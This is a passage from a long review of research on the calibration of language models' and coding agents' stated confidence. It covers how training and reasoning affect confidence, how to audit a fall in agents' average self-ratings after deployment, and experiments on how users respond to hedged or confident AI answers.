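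After training, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency in arithmetic, but the reverse was true in medicine. On unseen kinds of arithmetic, which closely resembled the kinds it had trained on, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unseen medical subjects, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model reliably chose the same wrong option on many medical questions, so its accuracy on them was near zero, yet its confidence was often high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure guessing.

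When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Yax and colleagues measured how similar each test question was to the training questions and found that confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as similarity fell. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later, and its tracking of accuracy stayed limited to questions like those in training.

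The likely reason is that a model can detect from its own activations, on any subject, whether it strongly prefers one option. But it needs graded ophthalmology questions to learn that this preference is often wrong in ophthalmology. Training on one subject therefore makes stated confidence more accurate on others, because answers a model gives consistently are more often right than answers that vary. It does little to correct confident errors, the errors users most need to know about.

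A random split of marked questions would hide this weakness, because the training set would contain questions similar to each test question. Holding out whole subjects gives a fairer test. All ten models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger systems that check their answers may catch more of these errors.

### Reasoning models

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models that write out long reasoning before answering. This method rewards whole attempts, often only for a correct final answer. If the reward ignores stated confidence, it does not train the model to keep that confidence accurate. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

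In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* than earlier models. Podolak and Verma also found that reasoning improved DeepSeek R1's confidence ratings. This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding that answering and rating confidence together makes the two signals interfere with each other. The results may differ because Miao and Ungar used a base Qwen model, while DeepSeek R1 was trained to reason and instructed to keep reassessing its confidence.

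Corrections that act inside the model are also harder to apply to reasoning models. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Copying activations at the line break after the answer still changed the confidence rating. But overwriting them with an average had no clear effect, because information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning. Changing activations at one position may therefore leave the model able to produce a high rating from information elsewhere.

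Mapping ratings to measured accuracy can correct overconfidence without any knowledge of these routes to overconfidence, but each reasoning setting needs its own map, built from answers marked right or wrong. In Podolak and Verma's tests, reasoning lowered the ratings of wrong answers but barely lowered those of right ones, so an 80% rating after long reasoning corresponded to a different accuracy than an 80% rating without it.

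## Explaining a fall in average self-ratings after deployment

Suppose a company has logged its coding agent's self-ratings since launch, and the monthly average has dropped from 84% to 75%. The ratings may have become more accurate, the work may have become harder, or someone may have changed the prompt. Any of these could produce the same drop, so the company needs other data to tell what caused it.

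### What companies have published

A search of news reports, company blogs and research papers found no public field study in which deployed agents' average self-ratings fell over time. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, might contain one. Without such a study, nobody knows how large or common these falls are, or whether accuracy changes with them, so it would be a mistake to assume that self-ratings normally fall after deployment.

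Cognition compares merge rates between Devin's colours but gives no averages over time. The most detailed public record comes from Mendral, a company whose agents diagnose failures in automated software builds and tests. Alba's *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right* covers 60 days and 36,564 investigations. The agent rates each finding, and the customer's engineers later resolve it, dismiss it or leave it open.

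| Confidence | Findings | Engineers resolved | Engineers dismissed | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 353 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| 70 | 712 | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| 80 | 1,554 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| 90 | 6,230 | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| 100 | 36 | 83% | 6% | 11% |

The figures don't quite support Alba's conclusion that the agent is more likely to be wrong when it is more confident. The table contains about 3,200 dismissals, but engineers marked only 81 findings as invalid in the same period. The other dismissals include duplicates and problems that a team chose not to fix. Alba suspects that many of those findings were wrong too, but this can't be confirmed from the record. About two thirds of all findings had a rating of 90, which leaves the average little room to move. If the agent lowered a tenth of its 90s to 80, the average would fall by less than one point.

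There is some laboratory evidence that stated confidence can fall within a single conversation. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% in the first turn to about 78% in the fifth. Its confidence on factual and technical questions stayed near 100%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change overall. The result for Claude had a p-value of 0.029 with only 15 observations, and with three models tested, there was about a 14% chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck. If the effect is real, a product's average rating could drop just because its users started having longer conversations. Ratings can also rise during a conversation, as Pitre and colleagues found when agents discussed their answers with one another.

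The table below lists the main possible causes of a fall after deployment.

| Possible cause | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Harder tasks | Recompute the new average using the old mix of task types |
| A different choice of tasks to rate | Compare the share of tasks that have a rating, and the stage at which the agent gave it |
| A new model or prompt | Run the old and new versions on the same tasks |
| Recalibration | Compare the raw ratings, before any correction |
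| Failures visible to the agent | Rerun the same tasks without the record of past failures |
| Chance | Compare the fall with the ordinary variation between tasks |

### Harder tasks

An agent states 90% confidence on every easy task and 60% on every hard task. It gets 85% of the easy tasks right and 40% of the hard ones. At launch, 80% of its tasks are easy, so its average stated confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76%, so it is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

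Users then give it more difficult work, until half the tasks are hard. The average rating falls to 75%, although the agent still gives 90% to easy tasks and 60% to hard ones. Accuracy falls further, to 62.5%, so overconfidence grows to 12.5 points even though the average rating is lower.

The same nine-point fall would mean something very different if the mix had stayed at 80/20 and the agent had lowered every rating by nine points. The average would also be 75%, but accuracy would still be 76%.

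| Situation | Rating, easy / hard | Average rating | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch, 80% easy | 90 / 60 | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| Later, 50% easy | 90 / 60 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Later, 80% easy, lower ratings | 81 / 51 | 75% | 76% | −1 point |

Anyone who has the average rating and the number of tasks for each type can separate the two effects:

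```
change in average =
    sum over types k of (new share_k − old share_k) × old rating_k
  + sum over types k of new share_k × (new rating_k − old rating_k)
```

The first sum is the effect of the change in task mix, and the second is the effect of changed ratings. When the share of hard tasks grows to half, the first sum is −0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = −9 and the second is zero.

Discrimination also depends on the mix of tasks. In this example, AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.74 when hard tasks become more common, because more of the wrong answers now come from the lower-rated tasks. The agent is no better at picking out its failures among tasks of the same type.

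Changes in the work are easy to miss, especially for someone who watches only the median. As Mendral took on larger customers, its agents had more history to search in each investigation. The 95th percentile of investigation time rose from 486 seconds in January to 1,255 seconds in April, while the median stayed near 134 seconds.

The calculation works only if the types capture what makes a task hard. If "hard" covers both a two-file fix and a rewrite of the payment system, the mix of tasks can shift within that type. The types should also be based on facts known before the work starts, such as the repository or the kind of request. If tasks were sorted by the agent's own rating, the ratings within each type could hardly change.

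### A different choice of tasks to rate

Devin has a setting that makes it rate every new ticket automatically. If a team previously asked for ratings only on tickets that an engineer thought suitable, turning this setting on will probably lower the average, because the ratings will now include tickets that nobody would have handed to an agent. Users can also change the sample, for instance by giving up on tasks with low ratings before the agent has rated the finished work, which would raise the average of the final ratings.

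Missing ratings can have a similar effect. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a test in which models rated their confidence that code avoided a particular distortion in predictions about children's risk. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when the prompt asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when the prompt offered categories. A company that switched from percentages to categories would gain ratings for cases like these. If the model tends to answer "N/A" when it is unsure what it is rating, the added ratings could well be lower than the rest.

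Average self-ratings also depend on when the agent is asked. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks had an average confidence of 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, and they succeeded 31% of the time. If a company moved its rating prompt from the middle of the task to the end, the average could fall by 12 points without any change in the agent. The ECE fell by the same 12 points, from 0.46 to 0.34, so the lower average accounts for the whole improvement in calibration.

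### A new model or prompt

A model update can change ratings and accuracy together. Barkan and colleagues had models from three families predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Upgrading to a more capable Claude model might therefore lower the ratings by reducing overconfidence, while a similar upgrade within the GPT or Llama family might not.

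A high average doesn't indicate a better model either. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) collected ratings from 18 models on a hard set of programming tasks. The models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.69. When one model had solved a task and another had failed it, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time. A company that replaced a confident model with a less confident one could therefore get better work and a lower average. But the 18 models differed in size and in how they ran, so we can't use this pattern to predict what an update to a single model will do.

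Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents mostly cope well with technical faults but vary substantially in how sensitive they are to superficial rewording of their instructions. Even a small edit to the task prompt can also affect some models much more than others, so it needs to be tested on the model in use, measuring accuracy as well as the ratings.

Some companies estimate confidence with a separate program that examines the agent's record of work, but such a program can stop working when the model changes. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) tested six confidence estimators on factual questions before and after reinforcement learning changed the underlying model. Four lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC, and the worst affected fell from 0.745 to 0.491, no better than guessing. One estimator hardly changed and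 another improved from 0.627 to 0.689. The estimators that lost the most used detailed information about the agent's steps, which the retraining had altered. An estimator therefore needs to be rechecked after the agent is retrained, even if its estimates look plausible.

### Recalibration

Recalibration can lower the average rating far more than any change in the agent's behavior. Mendral plans to adjust its displayed ratings to match how often engineers resolved past findings with the same rating. By the figures in its table, a 90 would become 41. The dashboard average would drop from about 85 to about 44 on the day of the change, even though the agent's work would be the same. Keeping the raw rating next to the corrected one makes this cause easy to identify.

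Some systems recalibrate continuously. In *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), a separate model called a critic estimates the chance that an agent's next action will help. After the task, another model reviews what happened and judges by majority vote whether each action was useful. The system stores these judgements and uses them in later estimates, while the critic's parameters stay fixed. A log of model versions alone would show no change, even as the estimates moved. The stored judgements also come from a model, so they occasionally need to be checked against real outcomes.

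Training an agent on outcomes may lower its ratings for some tasks more than others. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* mainly taught the agent which tasks it would fail, and did little to help it tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company that uses such training should look for lower ratings on the types of task the agent usually fails. It should also check types of task that were not in the training, since Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracks accuracy less well on unfamiliar subjects.

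### Failures visible to the agent

Many agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so past failures can influence their ratings only if the product puts information about those failures into the context, the text that the model receives. It might do this through a memory file, a long session or the history of a ticket.

Barkan and colleagues tested this with the nine coding jobs described earlier. Before each decision to accept or decline a job, the model could see all the earlier jobs, its own decisions and the results of the jobs it had accepted. The team chose the jobs from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved (the two newest models had slightly different jobs). They ran every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable jobs, 2^9 = 512 in all. Exactly half the jobs at each position were solvable, whatever had come before, so harder jobs couldn't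 explain a falling average.

An accurate average would have been 50%. Every model was still above that on the ninth job, after failing about half the jobs it might have accepted. Several models had lowered their ratings by then, mainly the Claude Sonnet models, while GPT-4.1's average hardly moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its average only somewhat, but by the fifth job it was accepting about half of the offers, close to the ideal share, and its profits rose as a result. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which jobs it could do.

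The prompt may have caused part of the fall. It told the models that failing an accepted job meant "you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future", and a message after every job reminded them to reflect on their successes and failures. A model could have lowered its ratings just to follow these instructions. The experiment also switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve a task before rating it. Models that can reason about past failures might adjust their ratings more or less than these models did.

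*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots that did not correct their estimates of their own performance after a task. The study asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as trivia questions and a drawing game similar to Pictionary. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article on the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, gives the most extreme result. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40, so its overestimate grew from about nine sketches to more than 13. People were also overconfident at the start, but they moved their estimates towards their actual scores.

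These results don't necessarily conflict. Barkan and colleagues told the models after each accepted job whether they had succeeded, and nothing in Bittel's article suggests that the chatbots learned their scores. Gemini had only its own answers to go by, and a model that misreads a sketch may well think it was right. Gemini also scored unusually badly, while ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. The chatbots in the study are now old, since the team collected data over two years and published in July 2025.

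Some models' self-ratings can therefore fall when the product shows the models their past failures. There is little reason to expect a fall from time in use alone. To test whether visible failures are the cause, a company can run the same tasks with and without the record of past outcomes in the context.

### Calibration under changing workloads

Armstrong's paper is about a system that sends the same question to several models and weights their answers by confidence. A confidence correction fitted to one kind of work can fail on another, so the paper's method, MARGIN, keeps updating each model's correction as results come in.

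It sorts a model's ratings into three bands: low, middle and high. For each band, it tracks the model's recent accuracy and recent average rating, then uses their ratio:

```
correction = recent accuracy / recent average rating
corrected rating = rating × correction
```

If a model has rated its answers at 90% on average and got 60% right, the correction is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, and a new rating of 90% becomes 60%. When a band has few results, the method borrows from the same model's other bands. Each new result counts for 4% of the running accuracy and the older results for 96%:

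```
new accuracy estimate = 0.96 × old estimate + 0.04 × latest result
```

The latest 25 or so results therefore have the most influence. Armstrong gave nine models fairly simple programming tasks, then harder ones. On the harder tasks, the uncorrected ratings had an ECE of 66.8 points and MARGIN's had an ECE of 13.0. Three other methods, which averaged over each model's last 200 results, had ECEs of 41 to 44 points.

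The size of that window probably explains much of the difference. There were only 144 harder tasks, so a window of 200 results always included some from the easier work. When Armstrong started all the methods on the hard tasks with no history, the three methods with windows did better than MARGIN. Slower updating also hurt MARGIN, whose error rose to 47 points when each new result counted for only 0.5%. Faster updating, at 8%, lowered the error to 10.4 points but made calibration worse when the tasks stayed the same and only the tests became stricter. A company that wants to react quickly to new work therefore has to accept a less steady estimate on familiar work.

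With a correction of this kind, a falling average can mean that calibration is working. As the tasks get harder, accuracy drops in each band and the corrected ratings fall too, though the raw ratings may hardly change.

### The harm of checking only selected outputs

All of this requires checking which answers were right, and a company might check only the answers it intends to use. To test the effect, Armstrong let MARGIN learn only from the result of the model with the highest corrected rating on each new task. The table gives the ECE across all the models' answers, in percentage points.

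| Change of work | Every answer checked | Only the selected model's answer checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple coding (HumanEval) to harder coding | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| Simple coding (MBPP) to harder coding | 11.9 | 41.8 |
| Science questions to business questions | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| School mathematics to competition mathematics | 3.5 | 9.2 |

When only the tests became stricter, checking fewer answers made no clear difference.

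The damage on the coding tasks comes from outdated corrections. A model that the system rarely selects provides few new results, so its correction still reflects the easier work and its ratings stay too high. But part of the damage may come from having less feedback. If nine models share the results of 144 tasks equally, each gets 16, and the old estimate still has a weight of 0.96^16, or 52%. If every answer were checked, each model would get 144 results and that weight would fall below 1%. Armstrong did not test a random sample of answers of the same size, a comparison that would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of answers.

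A company with a single agent can make a similar mistake. If its engineers review only the work they accept, they will probably overestimate the agent's accuracy. They can avoid this by reviewing a random sample from every level of confidence.

### Chance

Monthly averages vary even when nothing has changed. The uncertainty in the difference between two months depends on the spread of the ratings (their standard deviation, s) and the number of tasks (n):

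```
standard error = square root of (s1² / n1 + s2² / n2)
```

In the example with easy and hard tasks, the standard deviation is 12 points at launch and 15 later. With 100 tasks in each month, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 1.9 points. A fall of nine points is far too large to be chance, but a fall of three points could easily be.

This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Fifty tickets from one customer may share the same badly documented code, so they provide less information than fifty tickets from different customers. It is then safer to estimate the uncertainty by resampling customers rather than individual tickets. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. With 12 independent comparisons and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of seeing at least one apparent change when nothing has changed is 46%.

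### An audit of a falling average

A company has to start the audit before the ratings fall, because it can't recover the old conditions afterwards. Alba explains that Mendral can't simply replay its past investigations because by then engineers may have fixed the bug, a software dependency may have moved to a new version, or the machine may have restarted.

1. Set aside a fixed set of tasks at launch, drawn from real work and covering every important type. Save a copy of the code and tools as they were, and keep the tasks out of the agent's memory and out of any training.

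2. Judge the work by the success rule in the rating prompt, not by whether users accept it. One Mendral customer merged only 1 of 14 changes that the agent had proposed with high confidence. Alba read three of the rejected ones and found that the diagnosis was right in all three. In one case the team made the same fix in a different file.

3. Run the fixed set every month, and again whenever the model, prompt, tools or correction changes. Make several attempts at each task, since both the rating and the result can vary between attempts. If the agent has a memory, run the set with and without it.

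4. Draw a random sample of live tasks of each type and have someone mark them without seeing the ratings. Include tasks that the agent declined or the user abandoned, and record what happened to them.

5. Report the number of tasks, the share with a rating, the average raw rating, the average corrected rating and the accuracy for each type. Put the accuracy beside every average. Add AUROC for each type with enough failures to calculate it.

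Reporting by type can reveal errors that an overall figure hides. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a program that watches a coding agent's first steps and predicts whether it will succeed. The program's calibration mostly differed little across ten agents, but it overstated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training data and the sample of tasks, though a second benchmark did not confirm them. Although these predictions aren't self-ratings, averaging self-ratings over all of an agent's tasks can hide a problem in the same way.

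Comparing the fixed set with live work then narrows down the cause.

| Average on the fixed set | Average on live work | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Lower | Harder tasks, a different choice of tasks, or failures in the live context |
| Lower | Lower | A new model or prompt, or recalibration |
| Lower | Steady | The same changes, offset by easier live tasks |

Accuracy determines whether the fall is an improvement. If the average self-rating on the fixed set drops from 84% to 75% and accuracy stays at 76%, the agent's overall confidence has become more realistic. If accuracy also drops, to 60%, the agent has become worse at the work and more overconfident.

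The fixed set needs enough tasks of each type to measure this. With 50 hard tasks at 40% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points, small enough to detect the 20-point overconfidence on hard tasks in the example. With 50 easy tasks at 85% accuracy, the margin is about 10 points, too wide to detect a five-point overconfidence. Detecting that would take about 200 easy tasks, and preferably more.

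## What users do when an AI states lower confidence

A well-calibrated rating doesn't help users who ignore it, and it harms those it leads to reject right answers. Most experiments on this keep an AI's answers the same, vary the stated confidence, and record how people respond. In a single encounter, lower stated confidence usually lowers trust and reliance or leaves them unchanged. One exception is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), in which people's confidence in the AI averaged 3.52 out of 5 with one kind of uncertainty information, compared with 3.24 at baseline.

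Trust, reliance and the accuracy of people's final decisions can change in different directions, so a fall in one doesn't mean the others have fallen.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Later studies often build on *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 404 US crowd workers. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth group had no AI. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

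One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The team placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
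| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer is right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly affected every measure except belief in the AI's trustworthiness, which covers qualities such as competence and honesty. People were less willing to use the system when it hedged this way. Impersonal hedges did not significantly affect any measure.

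There is only thin evidence that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, only the intention to use the AI differed significantly. On agreement and accuracy, the impersonal group fell between the other two groups and could plausibly have matched either.

Participants' explanations suggest why "I'm not sure" discouraged more people from using the system. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. The system also hedged half its answers, far more than most products would, and one participant in the first-person group called it "very non-committal".

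### High and low confidence in a chatbot's answer

The effect was small in a much larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each person looked for at least 30 seconds at a phone screenshot of one question and one chatbot answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day.

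The answer came with one of six treatments:

- no indicator
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- icons for the sources and a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. With so many participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the level of confidence accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings. A randomly chosen person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than one from the low-confidence group only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the types of indicator, so even the drop from 85% to 30% seems to have changed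 ratings very little.

Correctness affected people's accuracy ratings no more than the confidence indicator did. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so people were poor at judging the answers themselves. The two effects roughly added together, so people rated a wrong answer with high confidence about as accurate as a correct answer with low confidence. An overconfident model could therefore cancel out what little ability its users have to spot its mistakes.

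Participants also said how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, but Warren and colleagues report this initial trust by type of indicator, not by level of confidence. Confidence labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Neither differed significantly from having no indicator. In this experiment, low confidence made answers seem slightly less accurate, but its effect on initial trust can only be inferred.

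On the next screen, participants learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.115), whereas correctness accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Warren and colleagues say that the indicator's effect disappeared, but it was already small. Their test statistics imply that the type of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the first trust rating and 0.2% in the second. The level of confidence still influenced how much each person's trust changed.

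These effects were small, but they may be larger in real use. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so they had little reason to study the indicator. The experiment also measured only opinions, so it can't show whether people would have followed the advice or checked it.

### What people understand by "85% confident"

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of answers with 85% and 30% confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

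| Reading | What "85% confident" would then mean |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | The answer has an 85% chance of being right |
| Share that is accurate | 85% of the answer is right and the rest is wrong |
| Match with the source | 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites |
| Already checked | The AI has verified the answer |

Each reading of a confidence score calls for different behaviour. Suppose an AI gives 85% confidence for an answer about a drug that contains ten facts. A user who reads 85% as the probability that the answer is right will think the whole answer is probably fine, while one who reads it as the share of facts that are right will expect one or two to be wrong and may look for them. If the score instead measures how closely the answer matches its source, an answer could match perfectly and still be false because the source is poor. One interviewee took high confidence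 to mean that the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

Some users evidently don't give a percentage the fixed meaning it has for researchers who score it against outcomes. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, and the experiment didn't ask participants how they understood the figures. If readings are as mixed in the wider population, that could partly explain why the average responses to 85% and 30% differed so little.

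Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers. Most looked for information elsewhere online or reviewed the sources it gave.

### Agreement, delay and changes of belief

Reliance is harder to measure than opinion, because people may reach the AI's answer by themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw its unhedged answers. The 22.5-point difference is a better measure of the AI's influence than the 80.9% alone. First-person hedges reduced that difference by about a quarter.

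The pattern was different within the hedged groups, where impersonal hedges reduced agreement from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. With first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, but the difference wasn't significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" lowered people's opinion of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "it's not clear" lowered their opinion of only the hedged answer. People also consulted other sources more often when the AI hedged. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

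Clinicians too became more cautious when an AI's confidence was low. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was an image classifier with 81% accuracy, so its confidence was a calculated probability, not text written by a language model. The clinicians first diagnosed images without the AI. They then saw ten images with only the AI's suggestion, and three sets of ten that also showed its probability for each diagnosis. Some of these sets also marked the suspected tumour.

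"Low confidence" meant that the AI's highest probability was under 90%. Compared with suggestions without a score, low confidence reduced trust by 0.16 points from 3.03 and agreement by 0.19 points from 3.22, on scales that go up to 5. It also increased diagnosis time by 0.131 from 0.260, in a unit the paper doesn't give. The paper calls this increase small, but it is about 50%. High confidence raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169), although the abstract reports a substantial increase.

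The design makes it hard to attribute these changes to the score. Suggestions without scores always came before suggestions with them, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The scores were also the AI's real probabilities, so low scores probably fell on the more ambiguous images, which a radiologist would hesitate over anyway. Warren and colleagues and Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning confidence at random.

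A user can also keep the same answer but become more or less confident in it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked claims with the help of an AI whose certainty varied. When the AI was less certain, people's confidence in their own decisions fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) directly measured changes in what users believed or agreed with. The study had 304 US participants judge 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions. Participants rated their belief in or agreement with each statement on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and then set the slider again. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"), and every participant saw all three styles.

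| Style of response | Average shift towards the AI's view | Influence the participant reported (0–100) | Moves away from the AI's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 61.9 | 17.5% |

Hedged responses moved people least. Plain responses also roughly doubled the odds that someone would change sides, compared with hedged ones, while emphatic responses had no significant effect on changes of side. The statistical models compared both styles with hedging and not with each other, so the apparent advantage of plain over emphatic wording is less certain. Even so, toning down "undoubtedly" to a plain statement need not cost an AI any influence. (The last figure in the table comes from the study's counts. Its text gives 45.1%, which those counts rule out.)

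Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, so some moves away from its view were misunderstandings. They did this about equally often with hedged and emphatic responses, so it doesn't explain why hedging produced more of these moves.

Wu and colleagues' shift measures how much the AI influenced participants, so a smaller shift is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. The AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct, although participants didn't know this. The smaller shift when it hedged on those claims therefore left them further from the correct answers.

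### Whether people make better decisions

Hedges improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time. When it was wrong, people got the right answer 33.0% of the time without hedges, 40.1% with impersonal hedges and 47.8% with first-person hedges. When it was right, all three groups did about equally well, at 88.5% to 90.2%. The hedges were random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers, and the gain most likely came from the extra checking they prompted. Even with hedges, people relied too much on the AI, since people without it got 64.7% right on the questions it got wrong.

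Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group reveals a cost. With an impersonal hedge, people were right more often when the AI was wrong (48.0% compared with 32.8%) but less often when it was right (83.1% compared with 94.8%). Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy, a:

```
change in the user's accuracy = 15.2 × (1 − a) − 11.7 × a     (percentage points)
```

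When the AI is right half the time (a = 0.5), the hedge gains about 2 points, but when it is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the hedge loses 9. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI. Even so, what helped with a search engine from 2023 may not help with a system that is usually right.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high stated confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the AI and make slightly worse diagnoses, but two numbers in their table are probably swapped. The table lists an effect of −0.015 (p = 0.020) for high confidence and a much larger effect of −0.087 (p = 0.675) for low confidence. Those figures imply that the first effect was measured more than thirty times as precisely as the second, although the precision was nearly equal on every other outcome. Until someone corrects the table, the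 study is better evidence about trust and agreement than about accuracy.

A puzzle experiment distinguishes more clearly between relying less on an AI and making better decisions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recorded games in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place but couldn't see what it did. They asked 210 people in the UK to read the conversations from that person's position and say whether they would accept each move. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. The last column below combines the two acceptance rates at that level of accuracy, counting every response other than acceptance as a rejection.

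| GPT-4.1's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Appropriate decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| With a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| With a description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| With a description, and hedges when the model reported uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

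The hedges in the third row required knowing which moves were wrong, so no real product could use them. In the fourth row, the team asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. People responded to these hedges too, but mostly by rejecting good moves. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 7 points and acceptance of right moves fell by more than 18.

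The trouble came from the model's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Participants were willing to act on lower confidence, but this helped them only when the model's confidence separated the two well. They also described what they would do instead of playing the game, so a partner in a live game might have asked for clarification at a different rate.

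### A rating on one answer and a general warning

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" also expresses uncertainty, but it applies equally to every answer. It may lower users' trust in the system, but it can't help them tell which answers to doubt.

In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, an experiment at the Dutch research institute TNO, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video of a first responder questioning a chatbot about a fire. One group received no information about the chatbot's reliability. A second group learned beforehand that it was about 75% correct. The third group received this general information and also saw specific parts of the chatbot's text highlighted, in dark blue where it was about 75% certain and light blue where it was about 25% certain.

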